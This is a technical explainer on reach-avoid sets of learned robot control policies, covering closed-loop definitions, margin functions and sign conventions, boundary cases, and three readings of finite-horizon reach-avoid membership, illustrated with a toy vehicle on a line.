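# Reach-avoid sets of learned control policies: how they are defined and what membership guarantees

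## Controllers, trajectories, and the two demands of safety and arrival

A reach-avoid set is a set of starting states from which a controlled system reaches a target region without entering a failure region on the way. Control engineers use such sets to find out in advance from which situations an aircraft, a car or a robot can finish a manoeuvre. The original definition includes every state from which some way of steering would succeed. A more recent definition applies to a single controller, usually a trained neural network, and includes only the states from which that controller succeeds. The difference matters once the controller runs on a real machine, because it may crash from a state where a better controller would have succeeded.

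### The closed loop

In control theory, a state is a list of numbers that, together with future actions, determines everything that happens afterwards. A car's state includes its velocity as well as its position, because a parked car and one moving at full speed have different futures even if they are at the same point on a road. At each time step, the controller applies an action a to the current state s, and the dynamics function f gives the next state, s' = f(s, a). A policy π is the rule that maps the current state to an action.

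A small example has all of these parts. A vehicle moves along a straight line, and its state is its position x, a real number. An action is a displacement, so f(x, a) = x + a. The "drive" policy returns the action 2 at every position, so the next position is always x + 2. The target set, meaning the states that count as arrival, runs from 5 to 7 inclusive. The failure set, meaning the states that the system must never enter, is every position greater than 9. The vehicle is allowed 3 steps, and this limit is the horizon T. Starting at 0, it passes through positions 0, 2, 4 and 6, and this sequence is a trajectory.

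Many trajectories can follow from the same state if the policy is not fixed. Fixing the policy π gives the closed-loop system s' = f(s, π(s)), and if nothing in it is random, the starting state determines the whole trajectory. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots, accordingly labels a trajectory only by its starting state and the policy. Starting states can therefore be sorted into those that succeed and those that fail.

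He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, trained a four-legged robot to run among obstacles at up to 3.1 metres per second. They don't need a formula for f. They assume only that the same state and action always produce the same next state, which a physics simulator computed during training. The action is a list of 12 target positions for the joints, which a simpler controller converts into motor torques. For the policy, that controller is part of f.

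The policy receives only an observation of the state, o = h(s), where h stands for the sensors, so the closed loop is s' = f(s, π(h(s))). For this robot the observation includes joint positions and velocities, foot contacts, the relative position of the goal, and the distances to obstacles along 11 rays fanning out in front of the body. An obstacle directly behind the robot doesn't change any of these distances, so the policy returns the same action whether or not the obstacle is there, even if that action leads to a collision. The observation also contains the previous action and the time left in the episode. Strictly speaking, both must count as part of the state, because otherwise the state would not determine the trajectory.

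Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. A program runs the current policy many times, scores each step with a reward, and adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected total reward. He et al. did this in simulation with 1,280 parallel environments, using a common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). After training, the parameters no longer change, so the network is a fixed rule.

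*Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) defines the finite-horizon task as reaching the target by a deadline T and avoiding the unsafe set until then. A vehicle that starts at −2 under the drive policy passes through 0 and 2 and stands at 4 when its 3 steps run out. One more step would have put it in the target, so whether −2 belongs to the reach-avoid set depends on T as much as on the policy. Li, Lee and colleagues (2022) dropped the deadline for this reason in *Infinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, since it is hard to predict how much time a complex or uncertain system will need. But users often want a robot to finish its task by a deadline. The training episodes of He and colleagues lasted between 7 and 9 seconds.

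### Safety and arrival

The vehicle has to satisfy both a safety property, which requires that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property, which requires that some good thing eventually does. Computer scientists used these terms before roboticists adopted them. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, credit the distinction to a 1977 paper by Leslie Lamport on proving computer programs correct.

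Formally, if a run of the system violates a safety property, such as "the vehicle never goes beyond 9", the violation happens at an identifiable point and no continuation from there can undo it. Whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still satisfy a liveness property, such as "the vehicle eventually enters the target". If the vehicle must arrive within 3 steps and does not, nothing it does later can make up for missing the deadline, so arrival within a fixed horizon is a safety property by the 1985 definition. People who work with reach-avoid problems may still think of it as the liveness half of the task, and the label matters little. The practical benefit of a deadline is that a finite run is enough to determine whether the property holds.

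Alpern and Schneider (1986) explain in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* that the two kinds of property also need different proofs. To prove safety, one looks for a condition that every step preserves. If the vehicle is at or below 9 and its policy always returns 0, it is still at or below 9 after the next step, and therefore after every later step. To prove arrival, one looks for a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever. Under the drive policy, a vehicle that starts below 5 gets 2 closer to the target at each step, so it eventually arrives.

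Safety and arrival are each easy to achieve if the other is ignored. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) observe in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* that a robot can typically stay safe by remaining at rest indefinitely. A trolley could still roll into a parked robot. A vehicle that starts at position 0 and always adds 0 never fails, but it never arrives either. The paper also notes that arrival becomes easier, at least in theory, for a robot that may violate its safety constraints. For example, a delivery robot may arrive on time by driving through a crowd.

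Designers of learned controllers face this problem when they choose rewards. He and colleagues penalised their running policy 100 points for an undesired collision. They also penalised it for standing still more than 2 metres from the goal while facing the wrong way, and rewarded it for speed. They tested policies in simulation with eight obstacles in an area of 5.5 by 4 metres. Each run ended in success, a collision, or a timeout, in which the robot hit nothing but did not reach the goal. With the speed reward doubled, the policy collided in 26.1% of runs and timed out in 0.6%. A different policy, trained with a constrained variant of PPO and half the normal speed reward, collided in 7.4% of runs and timed out in 43.5%.

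Judged on collisions alone, the cautious policy was much better than the reckless one, but it reached the goal in only 49.1% of runs, against 73.3%. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the cautious policy's timeout rate varied considerably across its three training runs (the standard deviation was 11.1 points). There is little doubt, however, that the cautious policy had fewer collisions but more failures to arrive.

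A sum of rewards is only a proxy for safety and arrival, because it does not directly express whether a whole trajectory meets both demands. Hsu and colleagues tried the usual approach of training on such a sum with a point that moves steadily upward and can steer only sideways. They gave a reward of 1 for entering a target box and a penalty for hitting an obstacle, and the results were decent only when they set the penalty well. On a second map, with two thin obstacles, policies trained this way failed to steer around the obstacles from the central region below, even when training episodes ended at the first collision.

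### Why two separate answers do not combine

The demands of safety and arrival have to be analyzed together. The safe set, as Hsu and colleagues call it, contains all states from which the controller can keep out of the failure set forever. The reach set contains all states from which it can get to the target, regardless of failures. Hsu and colleagues give two reasons why the states in both sets are not the same as the states from which the controller can reach the target without failing on the way.

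One reason is that the actions needed to arrive may be incompatible with those needed to stay safe. Suppose that a ditch, too wide to jump, lies between the vehicle and its target, and that driving into it counts as failure. From a position in front of the ditch, the vehicle can stay safe forever by parking. If failures are ignored, it can also reach the target by driving through the ditch. The position therefore belongs to both sets, but their intersection should not include it, because no sequence of actions gets the vehicle to the target safely.

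The other mistake is to leave out states that belong in the reach-avoid set. A system that cannot avoid failing eventually may still reach its target first. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a car that must reach its target, a point where any conflicting traffic can see it, before it enters a road intersection. If the car approaches too fast to stop, it cannot keep out of the intersection forever, so its state is not in the safe set. But it passes the target before it enters, which is all the task requires, because a reach-avoid problem ignores what happens after arrival. Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning methods that enforce their constraints at all times produce needlessly conservative policies when the task is only to arrive safely.

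This is consistent with Alpern and Schneider's proof that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, because their theorem is about properties of a single run. One of their examples has the reach-avoid form: a certain event eventually happens, and only permitted events come before it. For one trajectory, "it arrives, and it does not fail before it arrives" splits into two parts that one can check separately. But when there is a choice of actions, "some plan arrives and some plan stays safe" is a weaker claim than "some plan does both".

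A fixed policy without randomness produces only one trajectory from each state, so the first difficulty, incompatible actions, disappears. The second difficulty remains, and the drive policy is an extreme case. The vehicle never stops, so every run eventually goes beyond 9, and a test that required permanent safety would reject every starting position. But a vehicle that starts at 4 reaches 6, inside the target, after one step and doesn't go beyond 9 until its third. Whether that later failure should count against the starting position depends on what the user wants to claim.

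Solving for two goals separately can also give the wrong answer when the task is to achieve either one. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) describes a point that starts at −2 and moves along a line for 4 units of time. Its velocity is u + d, where the controller picks u between 0 and 1 and an opponent picks d between −1 and 1. The controller wins if the point ever enters the interval from −1 to 1, or if it finishes below 1. The controller can guarantee neither condition alone, because an opponent who holds d at −1 keeps the point out of the interval, and one who holds d at 1 pushes it past 1 by the end. But the controller always wins from −2, because a point that never enters the interval stays to its left and so finishes below 1. Solving the two problems separately would miss this and count −2 as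 a losing start.

### Origins

Opponents of this kind were in the theory from the start. Rufus Isaacs's first paper on the subject at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, was *Games of Pursuit* (November 1951). Its first game had a driver trying to run down a pedestrian, according to MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*. In *Differential Games II* (1954), Isaacs worked on the mathematical definition of a differential game, a contest in which the players steer a system continuously. He published the theory only inside RAND until 1965, as *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* records. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the type of equation it solves, grew out of this theory. It uses a score for reaching targets and avoiding obstacles instead of one that adds up over time, and the sign of the best achievable score shows whether the task is possible, as Hirsch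 and colleagues explain. *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) gave a version for reach-avoid problems that was easier to solve numerically, and tested it on two aircraft that had to keep apart and on schedule in wind. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (Fisac, Chen and colleagues, 2014) extended the method to moving targets and obstacles without additional computation. The standard method solves these equations on a grid of states and was practical only up to about five state variables, so in 2021 Hsu and colleagues adapted reinforcement learning to the problem. They still looked for the best possible control. He and colleagues kept most of their mathematics but dropped the search over actions. They recorded 200,000 simulated episodes of a policy they had already trained for running, then trained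 a second network to predict from which states that policy would fail. Both approaches remain in use. *Safe Score Matching* (2026), for instance, defines a safety value for a given policy alongside the value of the best one.

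## Describing the target and the failures by the sign of a function

A program that searches for the best control or tests a fixed policy needs the target set and the failure set in a form it can compute with. The standard solution is to represent each set by a function that assigns every state a number, with one sign inside the set and the other outside. Listing the states instead would be impossible for a set such as the positions between 5 and 7, which contains infinitely many.

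### Margins and level sets

For the vehicle on a line, let l(x) = |x − 6| − 1. This function is −1 in the middle of the target (position 6), 0 at its edges (positions 5 and 7), and 5 at position 0. It is zero or negative in the target and positive everywhere else. The states where a function is zero or negative form its zero-sublevel set, so the target is the zero-sublevel set of l. The states where a function is zero or positive form its zero-superlevel set, and the states where it is exactly zero form its zero level set. The zero level set of l consists of the two edges of the target.

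For the failures, let g(x) = x − 9, which is positive exactly when the vehicle is beyond 9. At 9, g is 0 and the vehicle has not failed, so the failure set is the zero-superlevel set of g without its edge. Along the drive policy's trajectory 0, 2, 4, 6, the values of l are 5, 3, 1 and −1, and those of g are −9, −7, −5 and −3. The run succeeds because l falls to zero or below and g has not been positive up to that point.

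Engineers call such functions margins, because their size can be informative too. At position 4, l is 1 because the vehicle is one unit short of the target. The function l is a signed distance, which means that its size is the distance to the edge of a set and that it is negative inside the set and positive outside. The function g is also a signed distance, to the permitted region, so g(7) = −2 means that the vehicle can go 2 units further before it reaches the limit. But a margin need not be a distance. The function (x − 5)(x − 7) describes the same target, although it is 35 at position 0, which is only 5 units from the target. Any function with the right signs gives the right set, and the size matters only when a program has to learn from it.

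### Several conditions at once

Most tasks have more than one way to fail. A state that breaks any limit has failed, so its failure margin is the maximum of the margins for the separate limits, which is positive whenever one of them is. If the vehicle also had to stay at or above −3, the margin would be max(x − 9, −3 − x). Hsu and colleagues combine the margins for the map edge and the obstacles this way for their moving point. They do the same for a pursuit game in which one car tries to reach a target before another catches it. The attacker's failure margin is the larger of two numbers: how far it is outside a permitted circle, and the capture range of 0.25 minus the distance between the cars. The game's state includes both cars, so the pursuer's movement alone can put the game into the failure set.

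For a target, the maximum means that all the conditions must hold together. The vehicle's l is such a maximum, because |x − 6| − 1 equals max(5 − x, x − 7), so the vehicle must be at or past 5 and at or before 7. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (Thorup, Castelletto and colleagues, 2026) is about docking one satellite to another. The two-dimensional version of the problem has four conditions: the satellite must be within 0.1 metres of the docking position, moving at no more than 0.1 metres per second, within 0.04 radians of the correct orientation, and turning at no more than 0.05 radians per second. The target margin is the maximum of four terms, one for each tolerance.

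Taking the minimum of two margins expresses "or" for a target and "and" for failures. If a robot may recharge at either of two stations, its target margin is the smaller of the two stations' margins. If it fails only when it is both moving fast and close to a person, its failure margin is the smaller of the speed margin and the closeness margin.

These combinations keep the correct sign but may distort the size. For example, a point 3 metres to the side of a box's corner and 4 metres above it is 5 metres from the box, but the box formula of Hsu and colleagues gives 4 because it takes the larger of the two offsets. The docking margin also compares metres with radians, so its size depends on the units.

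### Sign conventions

Authors use different sign conventions, and some describe their own incorrectly. A paper by He and colleagues uses the same signs as the vehicle example, with ζ in place of g. The text calls the failure set the zero-sublevel set of ζ, but the formula that follows defines it by ζ(s) > 0, which makes it a superlevel set. The paper follows the formula, since a collision gives ζ = 1. The failure set is instead the zero-sublevel set of −ζ, excluding the points where ζ(s) = 0.

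Hsu and colleagues make a similar slip in an experiment with a simulated moon lander. They define failure by a positive margin, but the formula they print for the lander is the negative of the signed distance to the permitted region, so it is positive inside that region. The trained lander avoids the ground in their pictures, so the program presumably had the sign right.

Thorup and colleagues write both sets as sublevel sets and swap the letters, so that g describes the goal and ℓ the failures. Their formulas therefore use −ℓ. Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues (2025) reverse every sign in *Back to Base*, a paper on returning a robot to its starting area on time while it is still learning. In the table, V is the reach-avoid value, a number assigned to each state. The sign of V shows whether the state belongs to the reach-avoid set.

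| Source | Target set | Failure set | Reach-avoid set | Conversion to l and g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | l ≤ 0 | g > 0 | V ≤ 0 | none |
| He and colleagues | l ≤ 0 | ζ > 0 | V ≤ 0 | g = ζ |
| Thorup and colleagues | g ≤ 0 | ℓ ≤ 0 | V ≤ 0 | l = their g, g = −ℓ |
| Begzadić and colleagues | ℓ ≥ 0 | g < 0 | V ≥ 0 | l = −ℓ, g = −(their g) |

Reversing all the signs also turns every maximum into a minimum. At the deadline, Thorup and colleagues combine their two margins as max(g, −ℓ), while Begzadić and colleagues use min(ℓ, g). Using one paper's margins in another's formula may produce a wrong set without any error message. If the vehicle's failure margin were mistakenly written as 9 − x, every position below 9 would count as a failure, and the reach-avoid set would be empty. Evaluating the margins first at one state that is certainly in the target and one that is certainly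 a failure can reveal such a mistake.

After the signs are converted, the two definitions differ only at the boundary of the failure set. Thorup and colleagues count ℓ = 0 as a failure, whereas the vehicle is still safe at g = 0. They also claim that max(g, −ℓ) is zero or negative exactly when the satellite is in the goal and outside the failure set. This is not quite true, because if the satellite meets all four tolerances and ℓ is exactly 0, the maximum is 0 even though the satellite has failed by their definition.

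### States exactly on the edge

The vehicle's target is closed (it includes its edge), and its failure set is open (it does not include its edge). Hsu and colleagues use the same convention. For games against a disturbance, meaning an opponent or an unpredictable influence such as wind, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) recommend the reverse, open targets and closed obstacles, in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They found errors in several published level set theorems, which state that the sign of a game's value shows who wins.

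In their example with a closed target, a point rises at speed 1 whatever the players do. The controller and the opponent each choose a sideways push between −1 and 1, and the point's sideways velocity is the sum of the two pushes. The target is the single point (0, 0). If the moving point starts one unit directly below the target, it reaches the target's height only once, after one unit of time, and the controller wins only if the sideways position is exactly 0 at that moment.

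The opponent may react to what the controller does now but cannot know what it will do later. The opponent can win by pushing at full strength until the end in whichever direction the controller pushes first. If the controller starts by pushing right, or by not pushing at all, the opponent pushes right. To cancel this, the controller would have had to push left at full strength throughout, and it has already missed the first moment, so the point passes to the right of the target. If the controller waits only 0.001 units of time before pushing left, it misses by 0.001. The controller can make the miss as small as it likes, but it cannot make it zero.

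The value of the game from this start is therefore exactly 0, which is a win for the controller according to the faulty theorem. The value is also 0 if the point starts on the target, where the controller has already won, so a value of 0 does not determine the winner. This problem disappears if the target is open, for example all points less than 0.01 away from (0, 0). A fast enough controller then wins from below, and the value is strictly on the winning side of 0.

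Hirsch and colleagues show that the standard theorem can also fail for obstacles when the opponent cannot choose intermediate strengths. Let (0, 0) now be an obstacle, and let the opponent push only with strength −1 or 1. The opponent can bring the point as close to the obstacle as it likes by alternating very fast, so the value is again 0 and the theorem predicts a collision. But because the opponent cannot hold its push at zero, its pushes so far must at some moment add up to slightly more on one side. The controller can then push to that side until the end and miss the obstacle. The theorem becomes correct if the opponent can also choose strengths between −1 and 1.

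The omission of the condition on the opponent goes back to a standard 2005 paper by Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, and the closed-target error occurs in the paper by Fisac and colleagues on moving targets. Tomlin and Fisac both co-wrote the correction. They don't think practitioners have an immediate reason to worry. That seems right, since both counterexamples concern states where the value is exactly 0.

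For one fixed policy in discrete time, with no disturbance and a finite horizon, the correction changes nothing. Each state has only one trajectory, which contains T + 1 states, so the smallest value of l along it occurs at one of those states. If that value is 0, the vehicle was at a position where l is 0. For example, from position 1, the drive policy passes through 1, 3, 5 and 7, where l is 4, 2, 0 and 0. The vehicle is on the edge of the target at 5, which counts as arrival because the target is closed. If the target were open, this would not count as arrival, and the correct condition would be l < 0. The designer can choose either definition, provided that the inequality matches it.

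Over an infinite horizon, the sign test can wrongly indicate success even without an opponent. Suppose the policy halves the position at every step, so that x' = x/2, and the target is the single position 0, with l(x) = |x|. From 1, the vehicle moves to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but never reaches 0. Hsu and colleagues write their score as a minimum over an endless sequence of steps, but here l has no minimum, only a greatest lower bound, or infimum, of 0. If the infimum is used instead, the vehicle passes the test "zero or negative" without ever arriving. With a horizon of 10 steps, the smallest value is 1/1024, so the vehicle correctly fails the test. Adding a tolerance also helps, since the vehicle enters a target from −0.01 to 0.01 after seven steps. Simulation may hide the problem, because an ordinary double-precision number that starts at 1 becomes exactly 0 after 1,075 halvings.

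### Why margins should be continuous

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that its values at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states, which limits how steep the function can be. For the vehicle's l and g, L is 1. Hsu and colleagues assume that both margins are Lipschitz continuous, and earlier work used this property to prove that the equation for the value has exactly one solution.

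The simplest failure margin is a collision indicator, which is 1 during a collision and −1 otherwise. Its signs define the right failure set, so using it would not affect an exact computation of the reach-avoid set. But it is −1 whether the wall is a centimetre or ten metres away. A neural network learns by following slopes, and the indicator is flat everywhere except at the jump, where it has no slope. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) addresses the same problem in a safety condition that counts how many sampled possibilities lie in the failure set. The paper replaces the count with a condition on the underlying margins, and then replaces the minimum in that condition with a smooth approximation, because a minimum has kinks even where it is continuous.

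He et al. use a continuous target margin, l(s) = tanh(log(d/0.5)), where d is the robot's distance to the goal in metres. The margin is 0 at 0.5 metres, the distance at which the robot counts as having arrived. It is −0.6 at 0.25 metres and 0.6 at 1 metre, then flattens out further away, reaching 0.98 at 5 metres and 0.99 at 7. It stays between −1 and 1, the same range as the failure margin.

For failures, they started with the collision indicator and later softened it. Whenever a simulated run ended in an undesired collision, they replaced the margins of its last ten steps with values rising by 0.2 per step, from −0.8 to 1.0 at the collision. They trained one network on the softened margins and another on the raw indicator, and used each to supervise the running policy. A second, slower policy took control whenever the supervising network's output rose to −0.05 or above.

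| Simulated runs | Success | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Running policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% |
| With supervision, raw indicator | 81.7% | 14.7% |
| With supervision, softened indicator | 79.1% | 5.7% |

Softening the indicator cut collisions by 9 percentage points, far more than the variation across three training runs (standard deviations of 1.5 and 2.9 points). The drop in success was too small to mean much. Most of the prevented collisions became timeouts, which rose from 3.6% of runs to 15.2%. He and colleagues also mapped the outputs of both networks around three obstacles. The network trained on the raw indicator missed collisions at the sides of the obstacles, and its output had local low points directly in front of them that wrongly indicated safety.

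The relabelling smooths the margin but also enlarges the failure set. Five of the ten new values are positive, so the four steps before a collision now count as failures too. If the same rule is applied to the vehicle, the drive policy's run from 4 passes through 4, 6, 8 and 10 with relabelled margins of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The vehicle now counts as having failed before it moves, so 4 drops out of the reach-avoid set. But a run that starts at −2 is at 4 when its time is up, and in that run 4 keeps the margin −1. Position 8 also keeps the margin −1 if the vehicle is parked there. Whether a position counts as a failure now depends on the rest of the trajectory.

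For a fixed policy, labelling the failure four steps early has little effect on the reach-avoid set. A state from which the robot collides before reaching the goal is outside the set either way. Membership changes only if the robot reaches the goal and then collides within the next four steps. The lower collision rate therefore probably came from a network that had learned the set more accurately. This is unconfirmed, because the experiment had no comparison in which all five positive margins were 1, which would have enlarged the failure set without the gradual rise.

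The softened margin is not fully continuous either. If one run clips an obstacle and a nearly identical run misses it by a millimetre, the margin rises at the end of the first run but stays at −1 throughout the second. A signed distance to the nearest obstacle would vary smoothly between the two runs, but the program would have to track it from every moving part of the robot, because undesired collisions include contact with the thighs and calves.

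### Failures that no formula states

Collisions can be described by a distance, but many other failures, such as spilled liquid or broken dishes, are easy to recognise and very hard to express in terms of joint angles and positions. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) proposed learning the failure set from examples in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. In one of their tasks, a robot arm had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any.

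Their method starts with a world model, a network that compresses camera images and other sensor readings into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state z. The world model also predicts how z changes after each action. In one experiment, z had 544 components. They label recorded observations as safe or failed and train a second network, the classifier, to give each z a score ℓ(z). The failure set contains every z with a negative score, so −ℓ plays the role of g.

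Training penalizes a safe image if its score is below some positive number δ, and a failed one if its score is above −δ. With δ = 1, a safe image that scores 0.3 adds 0.7 to the total penalty, and one that scores 1.5 adds nothing. Without δ, a classifier that scored every image 0 would incur no penalty.

People only need to label failures that have already happened. If the arm jerks the bag upwards, a spill may become unavoidable before any sweets fall out, but the image at that moment is still labelled safe. The reachability calculation finds the states from which the arm can no longer prevent the spill. This is cleaner than relabelling, which puts part of the prediction into the failure set by hand. In tests, the resulting safety monitor had an F1 score of 0.984 (a combined measure of false alarms and missed failures, where 1 is perfect). The method also reduced safety failures by 63.6%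 compared with a policy learned by imitation.

A classifier's score is a poor measure of distance. The penalty is zero once a safe image scores more than δ, so training doesn't push the score of a very safe image above that of a barely safe one. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) tested the consequences on a simple car whose safety values could be computed on a grid, which ruled out errors from learning the value. With a classifier-like margin, all the sampled steering actions received similarly high safety values, whereas about half of them scored as less safe with a smooth margin.

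They also proved a bound for the problem of staying safe without a target. Let L_ℓ and L_V be the Lipschitz constants of the margin and the value, and let L_f be the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states under the same action. Let γ be the discount factor, a number just below 1 that gives later events slightly less weight. If γL_f is less than 1, then

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}.

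With γ = 0.99 and L_f = 1.005, for example, the value can be at most about twice as steep as the margin. This upper bound proves that a smooth margin is enough for a smooth value, but not that one is required, as the paper concludes. The evidence that a steep margin does harm comes from the car. With the discount factor that He and colleagues used, γ = 0.999999, the bound applies only if a step hardly ever moves two states further apart, a condition that is hard for a running robot to meet.

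Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no additional labels. They penalize steep slopes when training the margin, so that it changes gradually between the safe and the failed examples. On a real robot arm, their complete method raised the rate of safely completed tasks from 38% to 80%. Some of the gain may be due to two other changes. They also trained the value on a wider range of actions, and they corrected the robot's actions gradually, whereas the older method switched abruptly to a safety policy.

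Other papers change the scale of the score. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses tanh(0.1·ℓ) as the margin. At a score of 3 this is 0.29, whereas tanh(3) is 0.995, so the scaled margin leaves more room to distinguish higher scores. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) replaces the classifier with an unbounded signed function, because the usual training objective for classifiers saturates once predictions are confident. An unbounded function is less convenient for reachability, because the standard proof that the discounted equation has a unique solution requires bounded margins.

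None of these changes can recover information that the latent state lacks. If a safe situation and a failed one produce the same z, no function of z can separate them, just as the running robot's policy cannot respond to an obstacle directly behind it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares designs that use the safety labels at different stages. One trains a classifier on a finished world model, so the classifier can use only the information already in z. Another uses the labels while training the world model, which makes z more likely to keep the details that matter for safety. A third option is to train a separate encoder on the labels alone and leave the world model unchanged.

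The world model's predictions can also be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that an optimistic model may predict harmless outcomes for unsafe actions, and that the safety value learned from it then overstates safety. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy acknowledge that, with their own method, even a perfect solution would give an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

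## The reach-avoid set of one fixed policy over a finite horizon

Once the signs of two functions mark the target and the failures, a program can test a starting state by following the trajectory from it. He and colleagues define the reach-avoid set of a policy π by two conditions on that trajectory:

RA^π(Θ; F) = { s_t ∈ S | ξ^π_{s_t}(T − t) ∈ Θ and ξ^π_{s_t}(t′) ∉ F for all t′ in [0, T − t] }.

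Here S is the set of all states, Θ is the target set and F is the failure set. The robot is in state s_t at step t and the episode ends at step T, so T − t steps remain. The symbol ξ stands for the trajectory from s_t when π chooses every action. Its argument counts steps from now, so ξ(0) is s_t, ξ(1) is the next state, and ξ(T − t) is the state at the end of the episode. The symbol ∈ means "is in", and ∉ means "is not in".

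A state therefore belongs to the set if its trajectory is in the target at the final step and outside the failure set at every step, including that one. Time is discrete, so [0, T − t] means the steps 0, 1, …, T − t, and what happens between steps doesn't affect membership.

Under the drive policy, the vehicle on a line starts at x and moves to x + 2, x + 4 and x + 6 in its 3 steps. The last position must be between 5 and 7, so x must be between −1 and 1. No position may exceed 9, so x may be at most 3. Both conditions hold on the interval [−1, 1], so that is the drive policy's reach-avoid set under this definition.

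The formula of He and colleagues fixes the policy, so whether a state belongs to the set depends on one trajectory, and a single run is enough to check it. Hsu and colleagues instead include a state if there exists a control signal that takes the system safely to the target. Their definition gives the maximal reach-avoid set, and showing that a state lies outside it requires ruling out every possible control. The formula of He and colleagues requires that the policy actually lead the system to the target, although their verbal summary describes states merely "capable of leading" it there. For example, the drive policy takes the vehicle from position 8 to 10, so 8 is outside the set even if the vehicle could have reversed into the target.

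*Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (2026) applies the same approach to safety alone. It fixes a recovery policy and scores each state by the worst safety margin along the trajectory the policy produces from that state.

### Three readings

"Reach the target and avoid failure within T steps" has at least three meanings. The system may have to be in the target at the deadline or only to have visited it by then, and it may have to avoid failure until the deadline or only until it reaches the target.

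| Reading | Arrival | No failure | Drive policy, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | in the target at step T | from step 0 through T | [−1, 1] |
| (b) | in the target at some step k ≤ T | from step 0 through k | [−1, 7] |
| (c) | in the target at some step k ≤ T | from step 0 through T | [−1, 3] |

The vehicle is in the target at step 0 if it starts in [5, 7], at step 1 if it starts in [3, 5], at step 2 if it starts in [1, 3], and at step 3 if it starts in [−1, 1]. Together these intervals cover [−1, 7]. This is the set for (b), because the vehicle only moves forward and is at 7 or below when it arrives, so no run fails before arrival. Reading (c) also requires the last position, x + 6, to be at most 9, which excludes every start above 3 and leaves [−1, 3].

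The readings differ on positions 6 and 2. Position 6 is inside the target, so under (b) the vehicle succeeds before it moves. It then moves to 8 and to 10, failing on the second step when it passes 9, so 6 is not in the set under (a) or (c). From position 2, the vehicle moves to 4, 6 and 8. It visits the target and never fails, but it has left the target by the deadline, so 2 is in the set under (b) and (c) but not under (a).

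For any policy, the set for (a) lies inside the set for (c), which lies inside the set for (b). The first inclusion holds because a run that is in the target at step T has visited it by step T. The second holds because a run that avoids failure through T has avoided it until arrival. Arrival and failure can be checked separately under (a) and (c), but under (b) the failure check depends on the arrival step, because failures after arrival don't count.

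### When the readings agree

Suppose the vehicle has a different policy, which adds 2 to its position when it is below 5 and 0 otherwise. From any start in [−1, 7], the vehicle enters the target within 3 steps and stays there. From a start above 7, it never moves, so it never reaches the target. The reach-avoid set is [−1, 7] under all three readings.

The same argument applies to any policy that never leaves the target after entering it, as long as the target and the failure set do not overlap. A run that reaches the target safely at step k is still there at step T and cannot have failed in between, so every state in the set for (b) is also in the set for (a). Since (a) is the strictest reading and (b) the loosest, all three sets are equal.

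He and colleagues strongly rewarded their running policy for stopping at the goal. One reward applies only during the last second of an episode and is largest when the robot is exactly at the goal. Another equals the robot's forward speed divided by 4.5 metres per second while it runs in roughly the right direction, but equals 1 whenever the robot is within 0.5 metres of the goal. Even at the robot's top speed of 3.1 metres per second, running gives a reward of only about 0.69, so the robot gets more by staying at the goal once it arrives. The three readings therefore probably nearly agree for this policy, but the rewards don't guarantee that the robot stops, and the readings would still differ if it overshot the goal.

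Begzadić and colleagues prove a related result for the best possible control. If a controller can keep the system in the non-failing part of the target whatever the disturbance does, then the states from which the system can be in the target at the final time are the same as those from which it can arrive by then. For a fixed policy, the policy itself has to keep the system there. A vehicle that can brake could stay between 5 and 7, so it meets the condition in the result, but the drive policy doesn't brake, and its sets for (a) and (b) are different ([−1, 1] and [−1, 7]).

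The condition is also stricter than it looks. Strictly speaking, the target in Begzadić and colleagues' own experiment does not satisfy it, although they expect targets such as docking stations to do so. They control a cart with a swinging pole, and the target includes cart positions from −1.1 to −0.8 at speeds of up to 0.1 in either direction. A cart at −0.8 moving outward at 0.1 leaves the target at once, because no limited force can stop it instantly. The practical effect is probably small, since their trained carts finished episodes at or very near the target.

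A programmer can also make the readings agree by changing the model. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, assume that the target and the failure set are both absorbing, so the system can never leave either one. Then "has arrived by step k" and "is in the target at step k" describe the same event. A simulator has the same effect if it stops each run at the first arrival or failure and keeps the last state. A simulated vehicle that starts at 6 then stays at 6 forever, and all three readings give [−1, 7]. This is the set that reading (b) gives for the original vehicle, which would have driven on past 9. Someone who has only a list of successful starts from such a simulator can't tell what the original vehicle would do after arrival.

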